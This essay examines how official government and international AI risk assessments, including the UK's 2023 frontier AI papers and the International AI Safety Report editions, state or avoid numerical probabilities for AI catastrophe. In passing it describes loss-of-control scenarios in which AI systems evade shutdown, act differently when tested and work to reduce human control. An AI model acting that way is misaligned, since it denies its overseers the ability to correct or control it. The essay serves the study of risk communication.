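# How official government and international AI risk assessments treat numerical probabilities

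## The ways an official assessment can state a likelihood

Since 2023, national governments and international bodies have published assessments of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The dangers range from fraud, which already happens, to existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Individual researchers often give a percentage for the worst outcomes, and news reports now include figures such as 10% or 20%. Official assessments rarely give percentages of their own. They describe likelihood in other ways, and the choice of method affects what a minister or a voter can learn from them.

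### Risk and p(doom)

In technical use a risk has two parts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm", and the European Union's AI Act has a nearly identical definition. (Their report is the second edition of a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel.)

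The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 50% chance of 20 deaths both come to an expected loss of 10 lives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to loss of control, a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The paper argues that such an event can be as worrying as a much likelier one because its severity could extend to human extinction. At that scale, the size of the probability matters a great deal. With some 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 8 million lives, and a 10% chance is 800 million. Although the paper's definition of risk includes both likelihood and severity, it leaves the likelihood of loss of control open, describing it as a risk with "uncertain likelihood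 but potentially extreme severity".

Researchers who do give a probability usually speak of p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People use the term for different outcomes and time spans. Three public estimates illustrate the range.

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a September 2026 post in which Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. By September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 10% to 25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome", which need not mean extinction, without specifying an end date. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who later worked at the US government's AI Safety Institute, gave a roughly 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years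 of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Christiano's ten years start when somebody builds the technology, so they have no fixed end date.

These numbers are estimates of different things, so they don't show that Christiano was five times as worried as Hubinger. But some of the spread is real disagreement that no choice of definitions would remove. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gives 99.99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling".

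People who once gave numerical probabilities do not always continue to do so. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that by September 2026 Christiano was warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That sounds more urgent than the 2023 post, but a reader cannot tell from the phrase whether it means a higher probability.

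### Counted probabilities and judged probabilities

An insurer pricing a car policy estimates the probability of a claim by counting past claims per year of driving. Another insurer with the same records would get much the same figure, and both could check its accuracy against next year's claims.

There are no past cases of extinction by AI to count, so a probability for it expresses how strongly somebody believes it will happen. This is a legitimate use of probability, and some professions depend on it. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, describes how intelligence analysts work with data that may be missing, biased or deliberately misleading, and so express their uncertainty as subjective probabilities. However, readers cannot tell from a figure such as 10% alone whether it came from counting past cases or from judgement.

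In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 out of 24 AI risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes between late 2025 and late 2030. According to a note to the results, these values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". An insurer that puts the chance of a claim at 10% can expect about ten claims per hundred policies, but the panel's 10% is an average of its members' beliefs and doesn't support that kind of prediction.

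Judgements can still be tested in some cases. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's method is to tie each forecast to something observable, set a deadline and wait. Over many forecasts, one can then check whether events that a forecaster put at 10% happened about one time in ten. Harford points out that waiting for the deadline is an unsatisfactory way to test a forecast of human extinction. Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project that tries to address this problem. It uses AI systems as forecasters and has them also forecast smaller disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people, which people could observe and learn from.

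These AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills around a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The 2050 figure is incompatible with Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036, because killing everyone includes killing a billion people. At least one of the two estimates is badly wrong, and neither is based on a count that could show which.

### Seven options

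An official author therefore has to write about likelihood with little or nothing to count. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, list precise values, ranges and phrases among the ways to communicate uncertainty. A phrase such as "unlikely" or "realistic possibility" is a likelihood word, a verbal expression of probability, and it matters whether the author also publishes the percentages that the word stands for. AI assessments contain a few more options, which spare the author a likelihood of their own. Altogether there are seven:

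- A single number: "there is a 0.5 chance", in an example from Ho and colleagues.
- A range: "the probability is between 0.3 and 0.6", also their example.
- A word tied to a range: generative AI is "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025", from the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, where "unlikely" stands for 25–35%.
- An untied word: Bengio and colleagues call four different courses of AI progress up to 2030 "plausible" and attach no percentage to the word.
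- An attributed estimate, which is a probability that an official document or hearing reports as someone else's view and does not adopt: AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that six years of AI progress would soon fit into two, and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record on past forecasting questions) gave 8%, according to Bengio and colleagues.
- A scenario without a probability: AI progress stalls and capabilities in 2030 are largely unchanged, one of the four courses just mentioned, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up.
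- Silence: "Substantial risks may arise", in the Bletchley Declaration that governments signed at the 2023 summit, which the House of Lords Library quotes.

The first three ways commit the author to a claim that can be checked. If the UK government calls a hundred different events "unlikely" and seventy of them happen, anyone can see that its analysts misjudged the likelihoods. "Plausible" can't be tested this way, because a plausible event may or may not happen. An attributed estimate gives readers a number without committing the official author to it, though readers may well remember the number and forget whose it was.

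Some statements do not fit neatly into these categories. It seems better to count "may" in the Bletchley Declaration as silence than as an untied word, because it rules out only impossibility. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) similarly warns analysts against sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because they imply a judgement without making clear what it is. Official assessments can also report other people's likelihood words, for instance that some experts find an outcome "implausible" and others "likely". This resembles an attributed estimate but contains no probability.

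### The UK probability yardstick

The best-known official attempt to tie words to numbers in this field is British. Defence Intelligence (2023), the intelligence arm of the UK's Ministry of Defence, developed a common scale in the early 2000s, and analysts across the UK intelligence assessment community now use an updated form of it, the probability yardstick. The UK government's *PHIA common analytical standards* ask analysts to express likelihood in its terms and to explain any other wording they use. (PHIA is the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the office that looks after the yardstick.) The seven bands are:

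| Likelihood word | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The UK government prefers words to a figure such as 55% because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a bare figure would look more precise than the judgement behind it. Its scale matches each term to a range of probabilities, and the 2025 version marks most of the limits as approximate. The scale stops just short of 0% and 100%, so it has no term for impossible or certain events. The range for "realistic possibility" ends just below 50%.

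A gap of five percentage points separates each band from the next, and the six gaps together take up 30 points of the scale. Defence Intelligence says the scale is not continuous "to avoid a false impression of accuracy". If "highly unlikely" ended at 22% and "unlikely" began there, analysts with estimates of 21% and 23% would use different terms, and readers would infer a difference that neither analyst could defend. The gaps keep the probabilities covered by neighbouring terms at least five points apart. However, an analyst who believes the probability is 22% has to move up or down to find a term.

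The bottom of the scale is awkward for AI catastrophe. Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% coincides exactly with "highly unlikely", a phrase few people would associate with an alarming chance of human extinction. Below that, "remote chance" covers everything from one in twenty to one in a million or less. The width of that band hardly matters for a burglary or a border skirmish, but for an event that could kill 8 billion people, the expected loss ranges from 400 million lives at one in twenty to 8,000 at one in a million.

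UK analysts also rate their analytical confidence separately, as high, moderate or low. This rating describes how sound and stable the grounds for a likelihood judgement are. Analysts base it on the information they had, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They can call two events "unlikely" when one judgement rests on decades of good data and the other on reasoning that next month's news might overturn. For an estimate of AI catastrophe, at least the limited information and the complexity and volatility of the subject would presumably reduce confidence. Low confidence would be no reason to lower the probability itself, although the two are easy to confuse.

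### The documents, 2023 to 2026

National risk registers, which governments revise from time to time, print number ranges for many hazards, and legislative hearings bring witnesses' own figures into the official record as attributed estimates. The other main documents have dates, and their authors chose as follows:

- October 2023: the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit that does not represent government policy, used untied words and reported expert opinion without a figure. Its Annex B used words tied to the yardstick. In April 2025 the government added a report of scenarios for 2030.
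- November 2023: the Bletchley Declaration, silence.
- May 2024: the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) used untied words. The likelihood of extreme control failures "remains highly contentious".
- January 2025: the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used untied words at second hand. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some likely, and some a risk of modest likelihood.
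- July 2025: the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gave no likelihood and required developers to estimate one for systemic risks, which in EU law are large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Loss of control is among them.
- September 2025: California's Senate Bill 53 gave no likelihood. It included loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control.
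- October 2025: Ken McCallum, head of the UK security service MI5, spoke of "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems that may evade human control, and gave no likelihood.
- January 2026: a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in the UK Parliament called the likelihood of loss of control uncertain, an untied word.
- February 2026: the second *International AI Safety Report* used untied words at second hand for loss of control. For the pace of AI progress it used attributed estimates and the four OECD scenarios.

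## The 2023 UK papers: expert opinion reported without a figure

On 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published a discussion paper on frontier AI with two annexes. In the accompanying press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan called the UK the first country to "formally summarise the risks" of this technology. The government did not put a probability on existential catastrophe in any of the three papers. The discussion paper and Annex A describe expert opinion on it in words, and Annex B does not cover it.

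### Who wrote the papers, and from what evidence

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology issued the discussion paper to inform the summit talks. The government drew on published research, surveys, company announcements and press articles, and eight outside experts reviewed the paper. They included Yoshua Bengio, who went on to lead the International AI Safety Report, and Paul Christiano, who six months earlier had put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20%. The government states that the paper does not represent its policy or the reviewers' views, so the lack of a figure is not evidence that Christiano had changed his mind.

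The government also explains that the paper "focuses on evidence for risks" and that some experts think some of the risks are overstated. Evidence collected this way can show that a danger deserves study, but a reader would also need the evidence against the danger to judge how likely it is.

The UK Government Office for Science, headed by the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). Between April and September 2023, its staff reviewed the literature and consulted more than 50 experts from universities, AI companies and elsewhere, including Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Office cautions that many of its references are preprints, released before peer review, and that it could not fully cover every important consideration.

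UK government analysts based Annex B on intelligence assessments, research, expert views and open sources. They excluded military uses of AI and considered only the period to 2025.

| | Discussion paper | Annex A | Annex B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Published research, surveys, press | Over 50 experts, published research | Intelligence assessments, research, expert views |
| Period | No end date for loss of control | Scenarios to 2030, no end date for existential risk | To 2025 |
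| Status | Not government policy | Not government policy | Annex to the discussion paper |
| Likelihood of the worst outcomes | "Controversial" | "Highly unlikely" or "very low likelihood", in the view of many experts | Not covered |

### How the papers word the likelihood

The UK government's central statement on loss of control in its discussion paper is that the "likelihood of these risks remains controversial". The government reports that many experts think the likelihood is very low, while many others are concerned that losing control is "a real possibility" and could be permanent and catastrophic. It does not say how many people hold each view or what percentages they have in mind.

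The paper's references don't give a figure either. For the sentence about low likelihood, the government cites one opinion article, by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who urge readers in its title to focus on AI's real harm over "End-of-Humanity Hype". For the worried experts, it cites Hinton, Bengio and a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and over 100 AI professors signed that statement, but someone could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%.

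The government distinguishes a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions and find it hard to take them back, from an active one, in which AI systems work to reduce human control. The active kind requires systems that are disposed to do this and able to succeed despite countermeasures. Some researchers doubt that anyone can assess how plausible such a scenario is, while others regard it as the default result of current AI development. The first group's doubt is not a low estimate, and it cannot be averaged with a percentage.

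The government concludes that the risks need further research "regardless of likelihood". This argument is reasonable because even a small chance of catastrophe could justify the cost of studying it. The argument would be weaker for something as expensive as halting AI development, where the likelihood matters more.

In the summary of Annex A, the Government Office for Science finds "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that is misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled. (A misaligned system pursues its objective in ways its developers did not intend.) This excludes only a probability of zero, so someone who puts the chance at one in a million could accept it, as could someone who expects the worst. The Office is more informative in the next sentence, where it reports that many experts see the threat as "highly unlikely". It repeats the point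 in paragraph 87, describing a risk with "very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised".

The probability yardstick, which the Office reprints near the end of the annex, defines "highly unlikely" as 10–20% but doesn't include "very low likelihood". The Office doesn't say whether it was using the yardstick when it summarised other people's views.

Annex A also gives the worried experts less space than the discussion paper does. The Office mentions a "loud and contentious debate" and calls for governments to treat the risk as a global priority, but the only likelihoods of catastrophe it reports are low. A reader of Annex A alone would not learn that many experts consider a permanent and catastrophic loss of control a real possibility, although the government published both papers on the same day.

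A note to Annex A defines existential risk as "a risk of human extinction or societal collapse". This is broader than most definitions, because a society might collapse and later recover. Extinction or collapse must be at least as probable as extinction alone, so an expert could consistently call extinction very unlikely and collapse less unlikely. The Office acknowledges that definitions vary, but does not state which one its experts were using when they called the threat highly unlikely.

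### The reasons for caution in Annex A

Annex A gives no probability of catastrophe and does not explain why. Readers have to infer the likely reasons from what the Office writes about forecasting technology and about the risks.

The Office states that "Quantitative forecasting is a limited tool". Every such forecast relies on assumptions about the future and may leave out something relevant. For years, larger models trained with more computing power have performed better on standard tests. A forecaster can extend that trend, but it does not show what people might achieve by combining several AI systems, how laws will change or how much AI the public will accept. The Office adds that forecasts can draw on too narrow a pool of expertise and often overestimate or underestimate technological progress. It still sees a role for forecasts, which it considers stronger when combined with qualitative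 insight.

Researchers have surveyed experts, business leaders and the public about the future of AI since the early 1970s. The Office finds the results hard to compare because the questions and definitions differ. It also lists problems with small samples, poor design and selection bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. The UK government's discussion paper gives some figures for three surveys of AI researchers, which had 406, 296 and 734 respondents and response rates of 20%, 20% and 17%. If people who worry about AI are more likely to answer, surveys with such low response rates could overstate how worried researchers are. The researchers who ran the two earlier surveys looked for this bias and found no significant evidence of it, though they could not rule out differences they had not measured.

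Measurement is also a problem. In paragraph 92 of Annex A, the Office reports some agreement on which characteristics of an AI system would be most dangerous, including the ability to evade shutdown, to improve itself and to behave differently when tested. But it said that "universally agreed metrics" for these characteristics did not yet exist, and that protective qualities such as controllability were difficult to quantify. Without such measures, a forecaster cannot easily tell whether this year's model is closer to causing a catastrophe than last year's, and has little basis for revising an estimate.

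Human responses add to the difficulty because a new capability does harm only if the strategies for managing it fail, which the Office calls "hard to anticipate with precision". The Office also warns that AI companies need to attract investment and benefit if people believe their models are powerful, and considers these incentives highly likely to influence what industry figures say in public and in private.

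At least one expert the Office consulted was even more sceptical. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), the engineering professor Lionel Tarassenko called extrapolation "a very inexact process" whose results are often no better than random. If he is right, this counts against verbal predictions as much as numerical ones, because an expert who calls a distant event "highly unlikely" is also extrapolating.

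### Numbers for human-level AI, none for catastrophe

The Office has doubts about forecasts and surveys, but it reports numbers from both when it discusses how soon AI might match human abilities. According to Annex A, surveys from 2011 to 2022 gave dates between 2040 and 2068 for when human-level AI would be as likely as not to exist. The Office's own experts gave dates from 2025 to 2070, and some did not think human-level AI was possible. The Office acknowledges in a note that these experts were not a representative sample, but argues that their answers effectively show how uncertain experts are. The UK government's discussion paper also reports that the median respondent in some surveys saw a more than 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035, and adds that the surveys have been criticised.

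The Office could have treated catastrophe the same way by asking the more than 50 experts it had access to, including Hinton, for probabilities and publishing the range with the same note.

Other people's figures were available too. The 2022 survey of AI researchers that both papers cite had also asked about human extinction. The Office knew the answers were disputed, because it cites an article in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell asks whether half of the field really sees a 10% chance of extinction. Parliament already had a figure from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at "very roughly" one in six in *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, submitted during the Covid-19 pandemic. His figure covers pandemics, climate change and nuclear conflict as well as AI.

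The Office's reasons only partly justify this difference. Its criticisms of forecasts and surveys come from a passage on technological progress, so they apply at least as directly to the arrival of human-level AI as to catastrophe. Human-level AI is also no more clearly defined than catastrophe. The Office notes that experts disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks, and that people will probably dispute whether any given system qualifies.

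Catastrophe is harder to forecast in one respect because more has to happen. The Office explains that a model would first have to gain or be given control over systems with major effects, such as weapons or finance, and then be able to manipulate them while defeating countermeasures. Uncertainty compounds with each step. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three steps, and that a forecaster can only place the probability of each, given the steps before it, between 20% and 80%. Multiplying the probabilities gives a range of 0.8% to 51% for the catastrophe.

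Such a vague result is a good reason to publish a wide range with low confidence, but a weaker reason to publish no numbers, especially as the Office was willing to summarise expert opinion on the same question as "highly unlikely". That summary has the defects that the Office found in surveys, in a form that is harder to spot. Readers can see that a survey had a 17% response rate, but the Office does not tell them how many of the experts held this view or what it had asked them.

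### Annex B: firmer words over a shorter period

The analysts who wrote Annex B faced some of the same difficulties and responded by narrowing the question. The UK government explains there that fast progress, the lack of agreement on how to measure AI models and the breadth of the technology make its effects on safety and security hard to assess. For that reason the analysts kept to the key risks and to the period up to 2025. Within those limits they used the terms of the yardstick freely. Their judgements about generative AI, meaning AI that creates text, images and other content, include these:

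- It will "almost certainly" (95–100%) continue to help less sophisticated attackers do things that were previously beyond them.
- Criminals are "highly likely" (80–90%) to adopt it as fast as the general population does.
- There is a "realistic possibility" (40–50%) that it will speed up the development of some other technologies, such as quantum computing.
- The pace of development is "unlikely" (25–35%) to slow by 2025.
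- Open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, are "highly unlikely" (10–20%) to be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025.

Several of these statements name an outcome and a deadline, so anyone can compare them with what happened. For example, AI progress did not slow. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes a dramatic advance in capabilities since 2023. But one outcome cannot show whether 25–35% was the right range for the probability of a slowdown. Others in the annex are much harder to check, such as the analysts' statement that there would almost certainly be risks nobody had anticipated, because almost any surprise would confirm it.

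The assessment leaves out the most extreme dangers because it covers only a short period. The analysts do not mention existential risk, and they mention AGI only to note that experts disagree on whether generative AI is a stepping stone towards it. The omission therefore does not indicate whether they thought existential risk was large or small.

A week later, the summit's delegates made a firm statement on existential risk by similarly narrowing the question, in this case to the models of 2023. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports the view from Bletchley that current systems were "relatively easily controlled" and "do not present an existential risk". This is compatible with the finding in Annex A, which is about future models.

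### Sunak's speech

Rishi Sunak (2023) presented the papers at the Royal Society on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. He described one of them, presumably Annex B, as an assessment by "the UK intelligence communities". After discussing chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime, he placed loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". This ranks it as less likely than the other dangers but doesn't indicate by how much.

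Sunak then quoted the 2023 statement on extinction and immediately reassured the public that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". He said that he did not want to be alarmist and that some experts thought it would never happen. His wish to avoid alarmism may help explain why the papers contain no figure, though nobody in government gave that as the reason.

Sunak went further than the papers. Annex A reports that many experts consider the risk "highly unlikely", and the discussion paper describes its likelihood as controversial. Sunak himself said "however uncertain and unlikely these risks are", which came close to adopting one side of an expert disagreement as his own view. He cited experts who thought it would never happen, but none who thought it likely.

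Sunak argued that leaders had a responsibility to act whatever the likelihood of the risks, because the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they materialised and some of the biggest developers were themselves warning of them. He pointed to £100 million already invested in a government taskforce and announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. But he also used uncertainty as an argument for restraint, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He gave no indication of how probable a catastrophe would have to be before he would favour regulation.

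He also proposed an international panel of experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to publish a report on the state of AI science, which became the International AI Safety Report.

### UK government wording up to 2026

The discussion paper still has its 2023 wording on likelihood. When the UK government updated the publication in April 2025, the only change it logged was adding a scenarios report as Annex C.

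The UK government's ability to measure AI systems has improved since Annex A. The institute that Sunak announced, now called the AI Security Institute, has evaluated frontier models since November 2023 in areas that matter for national security and public safety. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of results. Tests like these can show how close models have come to a dangerous capability, but anyone using them to estimate the probability of catastrophe would still have to judge how people will use the models and whether safeguards will hold.

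The wording on existential risk changed in June 2026, when the Government Office for Science updated its scenarios together with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. One key finding is that AI "could cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". As in 2023, the document is not a statement of policy.

The new sentence is more direct than "insufficient evidence to rule out", but it does not claim a higher probability, because "could" also excludes only a probability of zero. A bigger change is that the summary no longer adds that many experts see the threat as highly unlikely. The Office does not explain the omission, which may reflect a shift in expert opinion or a shorter text. The condition about government intervention is also new. It fits the scenarios, which leave out UK government action so that officials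 can test policies against them, but the Office does not state how much intervention would reduce the danger.

The Office had new evidence by then. It cites estimates by the research organisation METR that in March 2024 leading models could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take people about 4 minutes. By February 2026, the estimate had risen to tasks that take people 12 hours. The Office writes that advances of this kind have "materially shifted risk assessments", and gives severe misuse as its example.

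The Office still declines to estimate how likely any of its scenarios is, saying this is outside the scope of the work, but its reasoning is now more fundamental. Annex A raised practical objections about unreliable forecasts, weak surveys and missing metrics, which better methods could in principle answer. In 2026 the Office distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and argues that neither more data nor "calculating probabilities" can resolve such uncertainty.

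This argument is weaker than it may seem, because a probability can express uncertainty without resolving it, as the judgements of intelligence analysts do. The Office makes such judgements about other parts of the same future. It writes that AI systems will "likely" operate with even more autonomy by 2030, although the pace of AI progress is one of the uncertainties it built the scenarios on.

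## The International AI Safety Report: disagreement described, no probability assigned

Days after Sunak proposed an expert panel in October 2023, the countries at the Bletchley summit, the EU and the United Nations gave it a mandate by agreeing to support a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. The UK, which hosted the summit, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to deliver the report. The UK has also agreed to run the secretariat until the report has a permanent international host (UK government, 2025).

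The International AI Safety Report has appeared in three editions: an interim one in May 2024, the first full one in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Each edition discusses loss of control at length and describes how experts disagree about its likelihood, but none gives a probability for it, either the report's own or anyone else's.

### Who writes the report, and under what rules

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short list of principles and procedures, sets the rules for the report. The writers synthesise existing research and make no policy recommendations. They must state clearly where experts agree and acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement", but need not report how many experts hold each view or how far apart the views are.

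The rules also contain no scale of likelihood words. This is a little surprising, because the UK government said best practice in initiatives such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the principles, and the panel ties words such as "likely" to percentage ranges.

Bengio, as chair, appoints the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. Panel members who still disagree with a near-final version can have their views printed. In the interim edition, only Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, did so. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers might think the outlook bleak whatever they did. He also asked for more on human rights and the societal effects of AI, but did not mention the lack of a probability.

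The number of contributing experts has grown from 75 in the interim edition to 96 in 2025 and over 100 in 2026. Bengio kept companies out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest, but reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, among others, commented on both full editions. The writers had full discretion over the content throughout.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* organises much of its advice around the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting before evidence of a risk is firm and waiting until it may be too late. AI capabilities change within months, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect. A government that acts early may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, and may then be stuck with them, but waiting may leave its population exposed. The January 2025 report adds that a sudden leap in capabilities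 could make some risks impossible to mitigate by the time the evidence arrives.

The International AI Safety Report also describes two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments and companies can agree in advance on measures that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears, or they can require developers to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. Neither approach depends on an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

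Loss of control is a particularly hard case. The International AI Safety Report argued in 2025 that if the risk is substantial, technical and political preparations will take a long time, so a government that waits for clear evidence might start too late. It also told policymakers to consider the cost of preparing and the possibility that the risk never materialises.

How a government should weigh these two mistakes depends on how likely the risk is. A minister who believes that the chance of losing control is one in ten and another who believes that it is one in 100,000 face the same dilemma, but the first has a much better reason to act early. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that governments initiated the report because a clear understanding of the risks would let institutions "act in proportion to their severity and likelihood". For loss of control, the report includes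 extinction as a possible outcome but gives readers very little help in judging the likelihood.

The difficulty comes partly from the report's scope. The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and Bengio explains in the foreword that rigorous analysis can be especially valuable where uncertainty is high. Bias, privacy and copyright, which had their own sections in 2025 and have more evidence behind them, are no longer main topics.

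### Loss of control in three editions

| Edition | Expert views on loss of control | Likelihood | Main reasons given for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Implausible; likely; low likelihood but severe | "Highly contentious" | Little research, no agreed method |
| January 2025 | Implausible; likely; modest likelihood but severe | "Particularly contested" | Mixed evidence that is hard to extrapolate |
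| February 2026 | Implausible; likely enough to merit attention | "Uncertain" | Different expectations about capabilities, behaviour and deployment |

The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), is the most direct about the value of expert opinion. It says that because little research assesses the risk, expert opinion can offer some guidance but "cannot replace research". It already described three groups of experts. Some found loss of control implausible, some found it likely, and others considered it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

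The January 2025 report kept the three groups but described the third group's view as "modest-likelihood" instead of "low-likelihood". Most readers would probably take "modest" to mean higher than "low". The report doesn't explain the change, so it could reflect a shift in expert opinion or just an editor's preference. Readers could tell which if the report had tied either term to a range of percentages.

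By February 2026, the International AI Safety Report described only two groups. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others view it as "sufficiently likely" to merit attention given its potential severity. The second group now includes both people who expect humanity to lose control and people who think this is improbable but worth preparing for. Policymakers might want to treat these two opinions very differently.

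All three editions leave policymakers with much the same uncertainty about loss of control. The January 2025 edition called its likelihood, nature and timing "unusually ambiguous", and the 2026 edition used the same phrase. The 2026 edition reported more evidence about what AI systems can do, but said it was not enough to determine reliably whether today's capabilities and tendencies would develop into a loss of control.

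The editions are difficult to compare more closely because the outcome and the period vary. In 2024, loss of control meant that society could no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even when they were clearly causing harm. In 2025 it meant there was no clear path to regaining control, and in 2026 it meant that regaining control was impossible or extremely costly. An expert could give a different probability for each of these without changing their mind about AI.

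The executive summary of the 2025 edition describes expert opinion on loss of control "within the next several years", but the summary box of the loss-of-control chapter lists the same three groups with no time limit. Someone who thinks loss of control is implausible by 2030 but likely by 2060 would belong to one group in the first passage and another in the second. The corresponding summary in the 2026 edition has no time limit either.

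The probability of losing control also differs from p(doom). The International AI Safety Report points out in its first two editions that losing control of some AI systems would not necessarily be catastrophic. It compares this to computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. The 2025 edition adds that AI could cause a catastrophe without any loss of control, for example through malicious use. An expert's probability of loss of control could therefore be higher or lower than their p(doom).

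The report is much more definite about existing systems. All three editions state that AI at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. For the 2026 edition, this means AI before December 2025, when evidence collection ended.

The International AI Safety Report came closest to a forecast of its own in 2025. According to that year's report, nobody could rule out that AI would develop the capabilities needed for loss of control within several years if progress was extremely rapid, but this was "unlikely" if progress was slower. This judgement is conditional and covers only one of the steps towards loss of control. Deriving an overall likelihood from it would require the probability of extremely rapid progress, and the report gives only the range of expert views, with support for slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress. The 2026 section on loss of control does not repeat the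 judgement.

### Stated and unstated reasons

The International AI Safety Report gives several reasons why experts disagree, the most basic being the shortage of research. The interim report adds that there is no agreed method for assessing the likelihood of loss of control, or for predicting when AI might have the relevant capabilities. Without such a method, two experts who look at the same evidence cannot easily tell which of them is wrong.

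The existing theoretical results are hard to convert into probabilities. Some mathematical models suggest that most of the goals a highly capable AI system might acquire would give it a reason to resist human control. But important models of this kind assume, for simplicity, that a system is equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training. Developers can influence which lessons it draws, so a percentage calculated from such a model would not be an estimate for real systems.

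The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) says experts disagree about loss of control because they have different expectations about the three conditions for it. AI systems would need to have sufficient capabilities, tend to use them harmfully, and be deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity.

According to the interim edition, people often disagree about the more extreme risks because they have different expectations about what society will do to limit them and how well it will work. Anyone estimating a probability would therefore have to specify whether they assume today's policies, better ones or none. Two experts who agree completely about the technology could still give very different probabilities if one expects governments to respond more effectively.

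These explanations for the disagreement show why a number would be hard to agree on, but Bengio and colleagues do not present them as a principle against publishing one. They list a lack of "uncertainty estimation" about future capabilities and tendencies among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control, which suggests they would welcome better estimates.

The way the report is produced suggests other reasons. Its writers' task is to summarise existing literature, and making a new estimate would arguably exceed it. They can report other people's estimates, but under the interim edition's standards, a good source should describe its methods, engage with earlier research, discuss objections and acknowledge its limitations. A percentage that a researcher mentions in an interview or a social media post would fail most of these standards. A published survey might meet them, so they cannot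 fully explain why the sections on loss of control contain no figures.

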